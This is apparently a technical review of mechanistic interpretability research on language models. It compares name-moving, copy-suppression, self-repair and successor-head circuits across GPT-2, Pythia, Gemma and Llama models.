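3. Estimate how much each candidate raises the attention weight on "Mary". The estimate includes the softmax, so a candidate that raises the scores of all tokens equally counts for nothing.
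4. Remove the candidates one by one, strongest first, until the weight on "Mary" falls below a threshold. The removed candidates are the signals.
5. Do the same for the attended side, using the directions vₖ.
6. Move to the earlier heads that wrote the signals and start again.

The trace begins at the components that act directly on the answer's logit. For IOI, the attention threshold is 2.5 times the weight each token would get if the head spread its attention evenly, or about 18% in the fourteen-token example about John and Mary. The same steps work for Pythia and Gemma because ACC++ applies the rotary rotation to the token vectors before it uses the QK matrix.

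A signal found this way causally affects attention, but it may not affect the model's answer. Franco and colleagues tested for an effect on the answer by removing some of the signals. This often changed IOI performance measurably, while removing random signals had much weaker effects. A more serious limitation for Gemma is that the trace stops at MLPs, so it can show that an MLP wrote a signal but not what caused the MLP to write it.

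### Circuit sizes and readable signals

An earlier version of the method, ACC, evaluated components and directions separately and replaced the softmax with a linear approximation. It included many components that the attention did not depend on, especially in Gemma.

| IOI | GPT-2 small | Pythia-160M | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nodes per prompt, ACC | 205 | 123 | 688 |
| Nodes per prompt, ACC++ | 85 | 76 | 87 |
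| Connections per prompt, ACC | 639 | 354 | 7,086 |
| Connections per prompt, ACC++ | 154 | 147 | 215 |
| Signals given a description and tested | 13,406 | 15,316 | 22,223 |
| Interpretable signals | 63% | 50% | 31% |
| Median accuracy of the descriptions | 70% | 65% | 60% |

Gemma 2 2B has about 20 times as many parameters as GPT-2 small, but its circuit for a single prompt is hardly larger. These circuit sizes are node counts, which are not comparable with the 26 heads of the original GPT-2 circuit. A node is a component at particular tokens, so one head can count as several nodes. This is how ACC could find 205 nodes in GPT-2 small, which has only 156 heads and MLPs.

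The last three rows come from an automated test on signals from 100 IOI prompts. For each signal, Franco and colleagues searched 10,000 texts from the Pile for the pairs of tokens that matched it most strongly. A language model wrote a short description of the top 40 pairs. A second language model was then given 20 of these pairs mixed with 20 random ones and judged which fitted the description. A signal counts as interpretable if the second model accepted the strong matches significantly more often than the random ones.

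This is a low bar, because it only separates a pattern from noise. Guessing would give 50% accuracy, so the typical description in Gemma is only a little better than chance. In earlier work, features from sparse autoencoders, which researchers train to find readable directions, reached a median of 76% on a comparable test. The choice of texts doesn't obviously explain the gap between the models, since the Pile is Pythia's own training data and Pythia still scored below GPT-2. Gemma's signals may be harder to describe because of the model's larger size or its design, but three models are too few to separate these explanations.

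### Name order in GPT-2, wording in Pythia

To see how much the circuit varies, Franco and colleagues wrote 3,000 IOI prompts from 15 sentence patterns, each in two versions, with the repeated name first ("When John and Mary") or second ("When Mary and John"). They traced a circuit for every prompt the model got right and grouped the circuits by how many signals they shared. A signal is a particular component writing to a particular head along a particular direction.

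The circuits in GPT-2 small fall into two groups, one for each name order, and the sentence pattern hardly matters. In Pythia-160M, the circuits instead form many small groups that follow the sentence pattern, with little sign of a split by name order.

In GPT-2 small, many heads receive the same signals in both name orders, and induction head 5.9 is almost unchanged. Head 3.2 carries signals in one order similar to those head 4.7 carries in the other. The clearest difference is at name mover 9.9, where the combined signals at "to" point in partly opposite directions in the two orders.

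The position signal inverts when the two names swap places, so a single algorithm could account for the opposite directions. Something else must also differ to account for the two groups, because the grouping ignores sign and records only which component writes along which direction.

The traces suggest that head 9.9 finds the right answer differently depending on the order of the names. When the repeated name comes first, the right answer is the second name, and four heads mark it with a signal automatically described as the second item in a parallel pair. S-inhibition head 8.6 writes a matching signal at "to", and 9.9 attends to the name whose signal matches. When the right answer comes first, it can't carry this mark, and 9.9 relies on more general cues about parallel or repeated structure. In both orders, several MLPs and head 0.8 also mark the right answer as a proper noun, which raises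 the attention it gets from 9.9 and 10.0.

This account is plausible but rests on one representative prompt per name order. A language model wrote the descriptions, and the examples it was given for the "second item" signal were mostly code and formulas in which "2" follows "1" or "y" follows "x". A stronger test would be to remove only that signal and check whether head 9.9 attends to the wrong name.

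The differences within Pythia look less fundamental. Franco and colleagues compared a sentence about people working at a place with one about people commuting to a place. Most heads matched one to one across the two sentences and received the same signals. The main difference was in head 4.5. It marks the repeated name in both sentences, but in the second, which contains an extra "to", it also marks the repeated "to". This seems to help the model tell the last "to" from the earlier one. A small change in wording is therefore enough to add a step to the same circuit.

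### Gemma 2 2B

Gemma's circuits don't group cleanly by name order or wording. They separate somewhat by name order, but several groups vary in both. Franco and colleagues conclude that Gemma doesn't rely on a single circuit for each template and responds to finer details of the prompt.

They also compared two sentence patterns whose circuits overlap but share only some of their signals. One pattern begins with a place ("The store John and Mary went to had a drink") and the other with "Friends". Head 5.0 receives nearly identical signals in both, at "and" and at the corresponding name. GPT-2's previous-token heads also act at "and", so 5.0 may have a similar role. Heads 1.4 and 8.1 are also in both circuits, but they receive very different signals in each.

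These results don't identify Gemma's name movers or show how they avoid the repeated name. The signal descriptions that would help are less reliable for Gemma than for the other two models. Some of the variation between prompts could also come from the method, because ACC++ stops removing signals as soon as attention falls below the threshold. If Gemma has several heads that write nearly equivalent signals, small differences between prompts could decide which heads ACC++ includes, and the circuits would look different even though the model was doing the same thing.

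### The same heads in four languages

Franco and colleagues also wrote 800 IOI prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese, and traced them in Gemma 2 2B and in mGPT, a model trained on many languages. In each model, mostly the same heads and MLPs appear in the traces for all four languages, but the signals passing between them differ by language.

In mGPT, the circuits group first by name order and then by language, so a French and an English prompt with the same name order can have more similar circuits than two English prompts with different orders. Gemma's circuits group by language but not by name order, which fits its behaviour on English prompts.

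Circuits also tend to differ more between languages that are less closely related. The average circuit difference between two languages correlates with their grammatical distance (0.83 in mGPT, 0.80 in Gemma) and their distance by language family (0.88 and 0.84). However, four languages give only six pairs, and in Gemma the other four measures of language distance, including sound systems and geography, showed no significant correlation. Franco and colleagues describe the result as suggestive.

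The signals show that at least part of what the heads in Gemma's circuit respond to is specific to English or French, although a list of those heads would suggest that the circuit is the same in both languages. Comparing models by their heads alone could therefore miss such differences.

### Was the GPT-2 circuit an average?

In one sense the GPT-2 circuit was always an average. Wang and colleagues used sentences with both name orders and measured the average performance of their 26 heads over all of them, so a head that mattered for only one order could still be included. The result is better understood as a list of the heads that GPT-2 small uses for IOI than as a description of how the heads connect in any one sentence.

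GPT-2 small uses the same name movers and S-inhibition heads for both name orders, and the main difference is the information that reaches them. Grouping the prompts by heads alone separates the two orders less clearly than grouping them by signals. Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, offer a reason one head can handle both orders. They split each head's weight matrices into singular directions and learned which directions the model needed to keep its predictions. The name movers needed only a few, and these appeared to do several distinct jobs within the same head.

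This makes models harder to compare. If someone averages over both name orders in GPT-2 small and over 15 sentence patterns in Pythia, the two lists of heads may agree while the signals behind them vary for different reasons. Tigges and colleagues reported that GPT-2 and Pythia agree in the roles their heads play, but those roles can stay the same while their inputs change. A single list of heads for Gemma would probably hide even more variation.

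### How much the circuit depends on the task

The other study, Li and Subramani's *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), tested whether a task's circuit is consistent, meaning that the same parts matter for different prompts, and specific, meaning that those parts matter more for this task than for others. It covered Gemma 2 2B and Llama-3.2-3B, each with its instruction-tuned version, and Alibaba's Qwen3-4B. The six tasks were IOI, two-digit addition, Boolean logic, multiple-choice questions about an object's colour, and two sets of school science questions.

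Their IOI prompts come from the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (2025), a public set of tasks for scoring methods that find circuits. All five models scored 100% on these prompts. The benchmark also supplies a version of each prompt with the two names swapped, which makes the other name correct.

For each of 1,000 prompts per task, Li and Subramani scored every head and MLP and kept the top 10%. They counted a component as part of the task's circuit if it was in the top 10% for at least half of the prompts. They scored components with both EAP-IG, the method used for the Pythia results, and relevance patching (RelP), which uses a modified gradient. They then repeated the analysis with single MLP neurons instead of whole heads and MLPs. Unlike Tigges and colleagues, they chose a fixed share of the model and did not check whether that share could do the task alone.

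They tested each circuit by zeroing it. To measure how much it matters, they compared the damage with that from zeroing a random set of the same size and mix of heads and MLPs. To measure how specific it is, they compared the damage with that from zeroing the circuits of the other five tasks. The table's first row gives medians over models and tasks, and the other two rows give averages.

| | Heads and MLPs, EAP-IG | Heads and MLPs, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
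|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of a prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Damage beyond a random set, as a share of normal accuracy | 56% | 11% | 49% | 50% |
| Damage beyond other tasks' circuits, in accuracy points | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

Circuits made of heads and MLPs are consistent across prompts but hardly specific to a task. When circuits are found with EAP-IG, zeroing another task's circuit hurts a model's performance on a task about as much as zeroing that task's own circuit. Neuron circuits are much more specific, but few of their neurons recur from one prompt to the next. Replacing outputs with their averages instead of zeros led to the same conclusions.

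The reason is that the EAP-IG circuits of different tasks overlap, by 0.56 on average on a scale where 1 means identical. In the two Gemma models, the circuits for IOI and Boolean logic were identical, although the tasks have little in common. Li and Subramani also separated the components that two tasks share from those that only one task uses, and found that zeroing the components only IOI used did little damage.

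Unrelated tasks share components in Gemma and Llama, so overlap between two circuits can't by itself establish that the tasks share an algorithm. Overlap is commonly used to argue this, as Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick did for two tasks in GPT-2 medium. Li and Subramani didn't test GPT-2, so it is unknown whether unrelated tasks share components there too. The GPT-2 studies also used a small number of attention heads whose roles they had tested, rather than a tenth of all heads and MLPs, which may explain part of the difference.

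### IOI-specific parts in Gemma

IOI was the exception at the finer level, since zeroing its neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged in all five models. Li and Subramani investigated this in Gemma 2 2B using sparse autoencoder features. Zeroing the 256 features shared by at least half of the IOI prompts also left accuracy at 100%. But zeroing the most important tenth of the features for each prompt lowered the log-probability of the right name by 12 to 20 nats, making it at least 160,000 times less likely.

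They conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that pick out the right name differ from prompt to prompt. That fits the blurred groups that ACC++ found in Gemma. But the prompts use different names, and a feature for "Mary" can't help when the answer is "Kelly", so the features could vary while the steps of the algorithm stay the same. Zeroing a tenth of the features for a single prompt also removes about 1,100 to 3,100 of them, so some of the damage may be unrelated to choosing a name.

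### Heads or MLPs

The two scoring methods give different results for which kind of component does IOI. The table shows the share of attention heads in each IOI circuit; the rest are MLPs. The circuits in the 1% columns come from the top 1% of components for each prompt.

| Model | EAP-IG, top 1% | EAP-IG, top 10% | RelP, top 1% | RelP, top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0% | 5% | 100% | 81% |
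| Gemma 2 2B, instruction-tuned | No shared components | 5% | 100% | 73% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 40% | 65% | 100% | 60% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, instruction-tuned | 29% | 65% | 100% | 63% |
| Qwen3-4B | 9% | 71% | 100% | 74% |

According to EAP-IG, Gemma's most important components for IOI are all MLPs, while according to RelP they are all heads. Across all six tasks, the circuits the two methods find for the same task overlap by only 0.23, less than the overlap between EAP-IG circuits for different tasks.

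A top-10% circuit in Gemma has 24 components, and about 22 of the ones EAP-IG picks are MLPs, out of 26 in the model. Zeroing nearly all the MLPs would hurt performance on any task, so we can learn little about IOI from the lack of specificity in Gemma. RelP treats attention patterns as fixed when it computes its gradient, so it can't credit a head for changing where a later head attends, which is how S-inhibition heads work in GPT-2 small. It is more likely to find the heads that move the name to the last position.

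In GPT-2 small, MLPs matter without replacing the attention circuit, and the same could be true in Gemma. Path patching in Gemma while letting the MLPs recompute would show whether a similar set of heads performs the task.

### The IOI circuit during training

Li and Subramani measured consistency, but not specificity, over the course of OLMo-2-1B's training, using checkpoints released by its developers. The components that mattered were most consistent across prompts in the first 32 billion training tokens, and consistency then declined on every task. From 9 billion tokens until the end of the main training run, a larger IOI circuit, made from the top 30% of components, mattered much more than a random set. After a final stage of training on about 51 billion tokens of curated text, its advantage over a random set fell from at least 50% of normal accuracy to between 9% and 13%.

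Pythia's IOI scores, by contrast, stayed level once the circuit had formed. The two studies measured different things, since Tigges and colleagues scored the roles of heads and Li and Subramani counted individual components that recur across prompts. OLMo's training data also changed in the final stage, while Pythia's never did, so OLMo's late drop may reflect the new data more than the model's design.

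### What the Llama heads attend to

The closest look at individual heads in Llama comes from the overlap between tasks. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belong to the EAP-IG circuits of all six tasks, and 14 of them are MLPs. Li and Subramani ran 16 prompts per task and recorded where the three heads attend from the last position:

- Head 4.10 gives 76% of its attention to the marker at the start of the text, whatever the task.
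- Head 9.21 divides its attention about evenly between that marker and the prompt, and within the prompt it favours the answer labels of multiple-choice questions.
- Head 15.18 gives 74% of its attention to the prompt, more than almost any other head in the model. In IOI prompts, 47% goes to the names. In addition it gives 34% to the digits, and in Boolean logic 47% to the words "true" and "false".

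Head 15.18 attends to names from the last position, as a name mover does, but it attends to digits and truth values in much the same way, so it may be a general head for retrieving whatever the task needs. GPT-2's name movers might prove equally general if tested on addition. The attention figures combine both names, so they don't show whether 15.18 attends more to Mary than to John, and attention alone can't show whether it copies the name it attends to. The copy score that Wang and colleagues used on GPT-2 small would test the copying, and path patching into the head's queries would show whether anything directs its attention away from the repeated name.

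Neither study tests a Mistral model. Mistral 7B's design is close to Llama's, so a similar mixture of general heads and MLPs is a reasonable guess.

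## Copy-suppression heads and untied embeddings

Copy-suppression head 10.7 makes GPT-2 small slightly worse at IOI, but *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy et al., 2023) showed that the head improves predictions on ordinary text on average.

Pythia also has copy-suppression heads, even though its embeddings are untied and GPT-2's are tied. These heads seem weaker in Pythia, but the evidence doesn't show that untied embeddings are the reason.

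### How head 10.7 works

McDougall and colleagues use the phrase "All's fair in love and" as an example. The head acts at "and" in three steps:

1. Earlier layers predict "love" because the word has already appeared. The residual stream at "and" now contains a component along the unembedding vector of "love", the vector that determines that word's logit.
2. The head's query picks up this component. The key at the earlier "love" matches it, so the head attends to that word.
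3. The head's OV matrix turns "love" into a vector that lowers the logit of "love". The right word, "war", becomes more likely in comparison.

To see how often this happens, they replaced the head's direct effect with its average on a large set of web text and looked at the 5% of predictions where this mattered most. These account for half of the head's benefit to the model. In 80% of a sample of these predictions, the model was about to predict a token from the context, the head attended to that token, and the token was among the ten whose logits the head lowered most.

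### The effective embedding

Testing the mechanism in the weights requires a vector to represent each token, and the embedding works poorly for this in GPT-2 small. When McDougall and colleagues deleted the embedding from the residual stream just after the first MLP layer, the average loss on 3,000 documents fell slightly, from 3.047 to 3.044. From that point on, the model evidently identifies tokens by the first MLP layer's output.

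Researchers use the first MLP layer's output for a single token as its effective embedding. In GPT-2, computing it requires ablating the first attention layer to keep out information from other tokens. Pythia's parallel layers make this step unnecessary. Gated first MLP layers, as in Llama and Gemma, may not have the same function.

Tied embeddings are likely one reason GPT-2 needs a second representation of each token. The same vector represents a token at the input and predicts it at the output, so leaving that vector in the residual stream pushes the model to predict the current token again, which is rarely right. The first MLP layer can avoid this by giving the token a different vector for later layers to read.

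### Testing the mechanism in the weights

Write e(t) for the effective embedding of token t and u(t) for its unembedding vector. McDougall and colleagues tested the two halves of the head separately:

attention score = u(s)ᵀ · QK · e(t)

change in the logit of s = u(s)ᵀ · OV · e(t)

The first formula gives the score when the model is predicting s and an earlier token is t. A copy-suppression head should give the highest score when s and t are the same, and this was true for 95.7% of the vocabulary. The second formula gives the effect on the logit of s when the head attends to t. For 84.7% of tokens, the attended token was among the ten whose logits fell most. Many of the exceptions were function words such as "of" and "the".

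These tests treat each position as if it contained a single token and nothing else. To measure how much of the head's behaviour on real text they capture, McDougall and colleagues removed everything from its output except two things. They kept the output only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and from that output they kept only the part that lowers the attended token's own logit. They then compared the change in the model's predictions with the change from ablating the head's direct effect completely:

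share explained = 1 − (change with the two parts kept) / (change with the head ablated)

The result was 76.9%. Restricting only what the head writes gave 81.1%, and restricting only where it attends gave 95.2%.

The 76.9% is a strong result for a single head on general text, but it leaves part of the query unexplained. The test selects tokens by how strongly the model predicts them, without checking that the query reads this from the unembedding direction. When McDougall and colleagues recomputed the attention using only that direction, they recovered 25% of the head's effect. Allowing related words, such as "prison" for "prisons", and fitting a correction for each token raised this to 61%. The query also reads something outside the unembedding direction that they could not interpret.

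The measure is also not very selective. Head 10.7 scored highest, but many other heads in the last three layers of GPT-2 small scored above 50%. This matters for Pythia because Tigges and colleagues counted any head that scored above 10% as a copy-suppression head.

### What tied embeddings could make easier

In a tied model, the same vector represents "love" at the input and predicts it at the output. A head could then find an earlier "love" with a QK matrix that gives a high score to any vector paired with itself. In an untied model, the QK matrix has to learn to pair each unembedding vector with a different vector for the same token. One matrix has to do this for about 50,000 tokens, so it probably works only if the two sets of vectors have a similar structure, for example with names close to other names in both.

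The OV half of copy suppression should be no harder to implement in an untied model than in a tied one. Name movers in Pythia map a token's input representation to its unembedding vector, and a copy-suppression head needs only the same mapping with the opposite sign.

Head 10.7 doesn't seem to rely on the shortcut. When McDougall and colleagues repeated the QK test with the effective embedding in place of the unembedding vector, so that both sides used the same representation of a token, the match became much weaker. GPT-2's head has therefore learned to pair two different representations, as a head in Pythia must, which suggests tying matters less than it first appears.

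Tied embeddings could also affect why the heads form. One theory McDougall and colleagues discuss is that the heads cancel a tied model's tendency to predict the current token again. This can't be the whole explanation, because they also found copy suppression in Pythia, which has untied embeddings. Their other two theories don't depend on tying. The heads may reduce overconfidence, and removing the direct effect of head 10.7 turns GPT-2 small from overconfident to underconfident. Or they may correct early layers that learn to repeat words too readily.

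### Does tying matter in practice?

McDougall and colleagues found the strongest copy-suppression heads in GPT-2 small and in GPT-2 models that Stanford researchers trained from scratch, all of which have tied embeddings. The QK test also works in GPT-2 medium, where the two heads that stood out were among the three that most suppressed the correct name in the IOI task. The effect was weaker in Pythia.

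This fits the idea that tying helps, but Pythia differs from GPT-2 in other ways too. For example, EleutherAI trained Pythia without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a model during training. Any of these differences could weaken the heads.

Gemma would be a useful comparison because it combines tied embeddings with rotary positions. If Gemma had strong copy-suppression heads and Llama 3 8B, which is untied, did not, tying would be a plausible reason. McDougall and colleagues did not examine Gemma, and neither did the later studies of Pythia. They also did not test the effect of tying directly by training two models that differ only in whether the embeddings are tied. The Llama 3 family would allow a comparison without new training, since its 1B and 3B models are tied and its 8B model is not, but these models also differ in size.

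### Which name the heads lower in Pythia

Tigges and colleagues suggest that Pythia's copy-suppression heads lower John's score rather than Mary's because the model already predicts both names strongly before these heads act, and the heads lower the name that occurs more often. The mechanism could therefore be the same in GPT-2 and Pythia, with only its input changed.

Their method may exaggerate the difference because they counted a head only if ablating it reduced the logit difference, meaning that the head was helping. A head that lowered Mary's score, as head 10.7 does in GPT-2, would have been excluded even if it were a perfect copy-suppression head.

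Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (*When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, 2026) found the opposite effect in Pythia. They identified copy-suppression heads with OV and QK tests based on those of McDougall and colleagues, then added up the heads' direct contributions to the logit difference between the right and wrong names. The heads reduced this difference by about 1.1 logits in Pythia-410M, a quarter of its normal value, and by 0.2 logits in Pythia-12B, or about 5%.

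Both results could be correct if Pythia has some heads that lower the right name and others that lower the wrong one. Pythia-410M is the best model to check, because the heads Gupta and colleagues found there hurt performance on balance, while another study found that its head 12.12 helps by lowering the repeated name. Running the weight tests on 12.12 would show whether it is a copy-suppression head or lowers the repeated name for some other reason.

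The Pythia-410M result is also evidence against tied embeddings being the main influence on the strength of copy suppression. Gupta and colleagues found that copy suppression reduced the logit difference by 25% in Pythia-410M, which has untied embeddings, but by only about 9% in GPT-2 XL, which has tied ones. However, GPT-2 XL is larger, and copy suppression weakens as Pythia models get larger.

### Copying develops before suppression

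*Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026), which identified 12.12, followed Pythia-160M, 410M and 1B through training and found a short period in which the models preferred the wrong name. At its lowest point, Pythia-160M scored the right name above the repeated one in only 31.7% of IOI prompts, compared with 50% for guessing. Neither name was likely at that stage, with an average probability of 2.4% for the repeated name and 1.2% for the right one.

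General ability kept improving during the dip in IOI performance, which reached its low point at step 2,000. The model's loss on a fixed sample of text fell from 3.73 at step 1,000 to 2.68 at step 10,000. The dip also occurred in all nine additional training runs of the 160M model, which differed in random seed, data order or starting weights.

Dahiya and Blondin attribute the dip to heads that copy the repeated name before the model has learned to suppress it. They tested the two parts of this explanation separately.

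To find the copying heads, they looked for heads whose removal improved the model's preference at the low point. They then replaced these heads' outputs at the last position with averages from prompts with no repeated name. In the final test, which used different names and sentences, this improved the logit difference in all three models. When they replaced the information the heads read at the first "John" with that of another name, the heads' contribution moved towards the new name, so the heads copy whatever name is there.

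To study suppression, they found the head in each fully trained model whose replacement reduced the logit difference most. This head attends from the last position to the second "John" and directly lowers John's logit. They then traced the same head back to the low point.

| | Pythia-160M | Pythia-410M | Pythia-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training step with lowest accuracy | 2,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Logit difference at that step | −0.753 | −0.702 | −0.543 |
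| Change from replacing the copying heads | +0.804 | +0.285 | +0.381 |
| Suppressing head | 8.9 | 12.12 | 11.0 |
| Its attention to the second "John" at that step | 0.9% | 6.2% | 1.4% |
| Its attention at the end of training | 93.4% | 33.6% | 52.7% |
| Drop in final logit difference when replaced | 2.66 | 1.76 | 1.59 |
| Logit difference at the low point with the head's final weights | +0.849 | +1.876 | +0.984 |

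The last row comes from the most direct test, in which Dahiya and Blondin copied the suppressing head's final weights into the model at its low point and left everything else unchanged. All three models then preferred the right name on average, and the change closed between 35% and 68% of the gap to the finished model. Other parts of the model must also develop, but the head's absence explains a good part of the dip.

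This order fits the theory that copy suppression forms to correct early copying, which McDougall and colleagues had proposed testing by checking when each appears during training. That isn't proof, because the training data could produce the same order for another reason. Dahiya and Blondin suggest changing the data or interfering with copying during training to find out.

Dahiya and Blondin found a similar order in two of the Stanford GPT-2 runs. Early in training, information about the repetition made the models worse at IOI, and the heads that later mattered most for suppression had almost no effect. By the end, replacing those heads lowered the logit difference by 1.9 in one run and 1.5 in the other. These models have tied embeddings, so it seems a suppressing head can help with IOI whether or not the embeddings are tied. They don't claim that the GPT-2 models use the same circuit as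 Pythia.

### Self-repair in the IOI circuit

Copy suppression also explains part of self-repair, in which later components compensate for an ablated one. When the name movers in GPT-2 small are ablated and stop predicting Mary, the copy-suppression heads attend less to Mary and lower its score less, which offsets some of the ablation's effect.

McDougall and colleagues ablated the three name movers and measured how the direct contribution of every later head changed. The two copy-suppression heads accounted for 39% of the repair. Much of the rest came from the backup name movers. The name movers' output normally makes the copy-suppression heads attend to Mary but keeps the backup name movers from doing so. Without that output, the backup name movers attend to Mary and copy her name.

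Backup heads are therefore easy to miss. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked the heads of GPT-2 small by how much ablating each one alone changed the result. The eight known backup heads ranked near the bottom, but they ranked near the top after the name movers were removed. The chance that a randomly chosen backup head ranked above a randomly chosen other head rose from 60% to 94%.

*Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) found that self-repair after the ablation of name mover 9.9 increased as GPT-2 small was fine-tuned on IOI, and suggested that dropout might contribute. Dropout can't be necessary for self-repair, because Pythia models also self-repair and were trained without it.

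### Self-repair on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured self-repair outside IOI, in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 7B. They replaced one attention head's output with its output on unrelated text and compared the change in the right token's logit with the change in the head's direct effect, which is what the head itself adds to that logit:

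self-repair = change in logit − change in direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. Self-repair appeared in many later layers across all three model families. It was incomplete on average and varied widely between tokens, and sometimes the model did better after the ablation.

Part of the effect comes from the final normalization. In Pythia, nothing else can repair a head in the last layer, because the MLP runs in parallel with it, and yet many of these heads were partly repaired. The normalization divides the residual stream by a factor S that grows with the stream's length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the new factor S′ is smaller and everything that remains counts for more:

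change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) · original logit + (S/S′) · change in direct effect

Suppose the right token's logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term adds 0.30 and the second subtracts 0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21, and a 2% change in scale has hidden more than half of the head's effect. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization compensates for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they consider this figure rough. Llama's RMSNorm also divides by the stream's size, so the same compensation happens there.

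MLP neurons also contribute to self-repair. Some partly cancel what an earlier head has written, and they cancel less when that head is ablated. A few neurons usually account for most of this effect. In Llama 7B, which has 11,008 neurons per layer, a single neuron made up for at least 10% of the direct effect of head 30.8 in over 40% of the cases where that head mattered most. The neurons differed between prompts, so one can't list a fixed set of repair neurons for a model.

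Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation, but Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that it has one. In their account, the components that seem to compensate for an ablated component were already opposing it, and ablation only removes that opposition. This extends the copy-suppression mechanism to other parts of the model.

They tested it in Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, all instruction-tuned, by asking the models whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the effect on the answer. Ahmad and colleagues changed these neurons' values gradually, using a dose λ that is 1 in the normal model, 0 when the true/false signal is gone, and −1 when it has the value for the opposite answer. They then measured how much each later neuron or other direction in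 the weights contributed to the answer:

contribution = own + γ · λ

Here "own" is the part that doesn't depend on the signal, and γ measures how the component responds to it. A component that always opposes the signal gives a straight line with negative γ, whereas one that switched on only after damage would show a sudden change at some dose. Of 81 later directions, 68 had a clear slope, and 52 of those slopes were negative. The lines also predicted the responses at doses that Ahmad and colleagues had left out when fitting them.

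The high share of negative slopes may not be typical, because they chose directions that write words for true or false. The linear relationship also held only between −1 and 1, the range of values that occur naturally. In the IOI circuit of GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the same rule, and all seven opposed the signal. The result for Gemma and Mistral shows that this kind of opposition also occurs in models with gated MLPs and shared keys and values, but it doesn't show that either model has a head like GPT-2 small's 10.7.

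### Self-repair in larger models

Gupta and colleagues found that self-repair after ablation is weaker in larger Pythia models. They ablated the heads that retrieve the right name in IOI, starting with the strongest, and compared the models at the point where the removed heads had contributed 0.5 logits. Without self-repair, the logit difference would fall by 0.5.

| | Pythia-410M | Pythia-12B |
|---|---|---|
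| Normal copy suppression, in logits | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| Share of the loss offset by weaker copy suppression | 73% | About 10% |
| Total repair, in logits | 0.55 | 0.12 |
| Remaining drop in the logit difference | None | 0.38 |

Pythia-410M ends up slightly better than before the ablation, while Pythia-12B loses most of what the heads contributed. The larger model has less copy suppression to lose, and its other heads compensate less. In a separate comparison at a loss of about 0.8 logits, other attention heads offset 80% of the loss remaining after copy suppression in the 410M model and 9% in the 12B model. Gupta and colleagues report the same decline with model size in OPT, a family of Meta models with tied embeddings, so untied embeddings are unlikely to be the cause.

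The Pythia results suggest that larger models need less correction. In the four smaller Pythia models, up to 2.8B, the preference for the right name rises above its final value in the middle layers and then falls. In the 6.9B and 12B models, it is highest at the output. Copy suppression also tended to grow during training when this overshoot grew. The evidence is only a correlation, but it fits the order in which copying and suppression develop in the smaller models.

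An ablation that barely affects a small model can substantially hurt a large one, even if the ablated heads contribute equally to the answer in both. A comparison of GPT-2 small with Llama or Gemma would therefore need to measure the heads' direct effects as well as the damage from ablating them.

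## Successor heads

*Successor Heads* (Gould, Ong and colleagues, 2023) reported attention heads that map an item in an ordered series to the next one, such as Monday to Tuesday, in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 2 models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters.

The architectural differences between these models probably matter little to a successor head because its function depends mostly on its OV matrix. The head attends to "Monday" and writes a vector that raises the logit of "Tuesday". RoPE does not rotate the values that a head moves, and the OV matrix has to map a representation of one token to the unembedding vector of another whether or not the model ties its embedding and unembedding weights.

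### The successor score

The successor score measures what a head would write if it attended to a given token, and ignores whether it does so in practice. Gould and colleagues compiled lists of ordered tokens, including numerals, number words, days and months. Write e(t) for the effective embedding of token t (its representation after the first MLP layer) and u(s) for the unembedding vector of token s. The head's effect on the logit of s is then

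effect(t → s) = u(s)ᵀ · OV · e(t)

The score is the share of listed tokens t for which this effect is larger on t's successor than on any other listed token. For "March" to count, the effect on "April" must be larger than the effects on "May", "March" and every listed number.

Other researchers have used variants of this score, so the percentages in the table are not all comparable. Lan, Torr and Barez (2023), in *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation*, counted a success if the next item was among the head's top five tokens in the whole vocabulary. Tigges and colleagues wrote their own version of the original score because the code was not public. In *Circuits Updates*, an informal Anthropic research note, Ameisen and Batson (2024) also followed the original score closely, using an unnamed 18-layer model.

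| Model | Layers | Successor heads | Score | Next item must be |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 12 | 9.1 | 87% on numerals, 91% on number words | In the top five of the vocabulary |
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 20.17 | 33% | In the top five of the vocabulary |
| Pythia-1.4B | 24 | 12.0 | Highest in the model | First among listed tokens |
| Pythia-160M | 12 | 5.9, later 11.0 | Changes during training | First among listed tokens |
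| Anthropic's model | 18 | Three, in layers 10, 11 and 13 | About 80% for the best, 60% for the second | First among listed tokens |

In every model but Pythia-160M, the best heads are in the middle layers or somewhat later. Llama 2's score looks low, but the average head in that model scores only 0.46%, and only twelve of its 1,024 heads ever produce the next item. The score may also be based on very few tokens, because Llama 2's tokenizer splits numbers above 9. Lan and colleagues used only the numerals 1 to 9 for this reason when they searched the model for circuits.

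A high score doesn't guarantee that a model uses the head. Ameisen and Batson tested this by replacing each head's output with its average while the model read sequences such as "1 2 3 4 5". The three best successor heads ranked first, third and fifth by how much this hurt the model's predictions. The second and fourth heads, in layers 3 and 5, may help the later heads find the right token. A fast gradient-based estimate of each head's importance picked the same top head but otherwise agreed poorly with the other methods. The Pythia circuits come from a more refined estimate of the same kind, so they should be treated with some caution.

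### Features for the last digit

The tokens "4", "14" and "24", which have the same last digit, share a direction in the effective embedding. Gould and colleagues call such directions mod-10 features because they depend on a number's remainder after division by ten.

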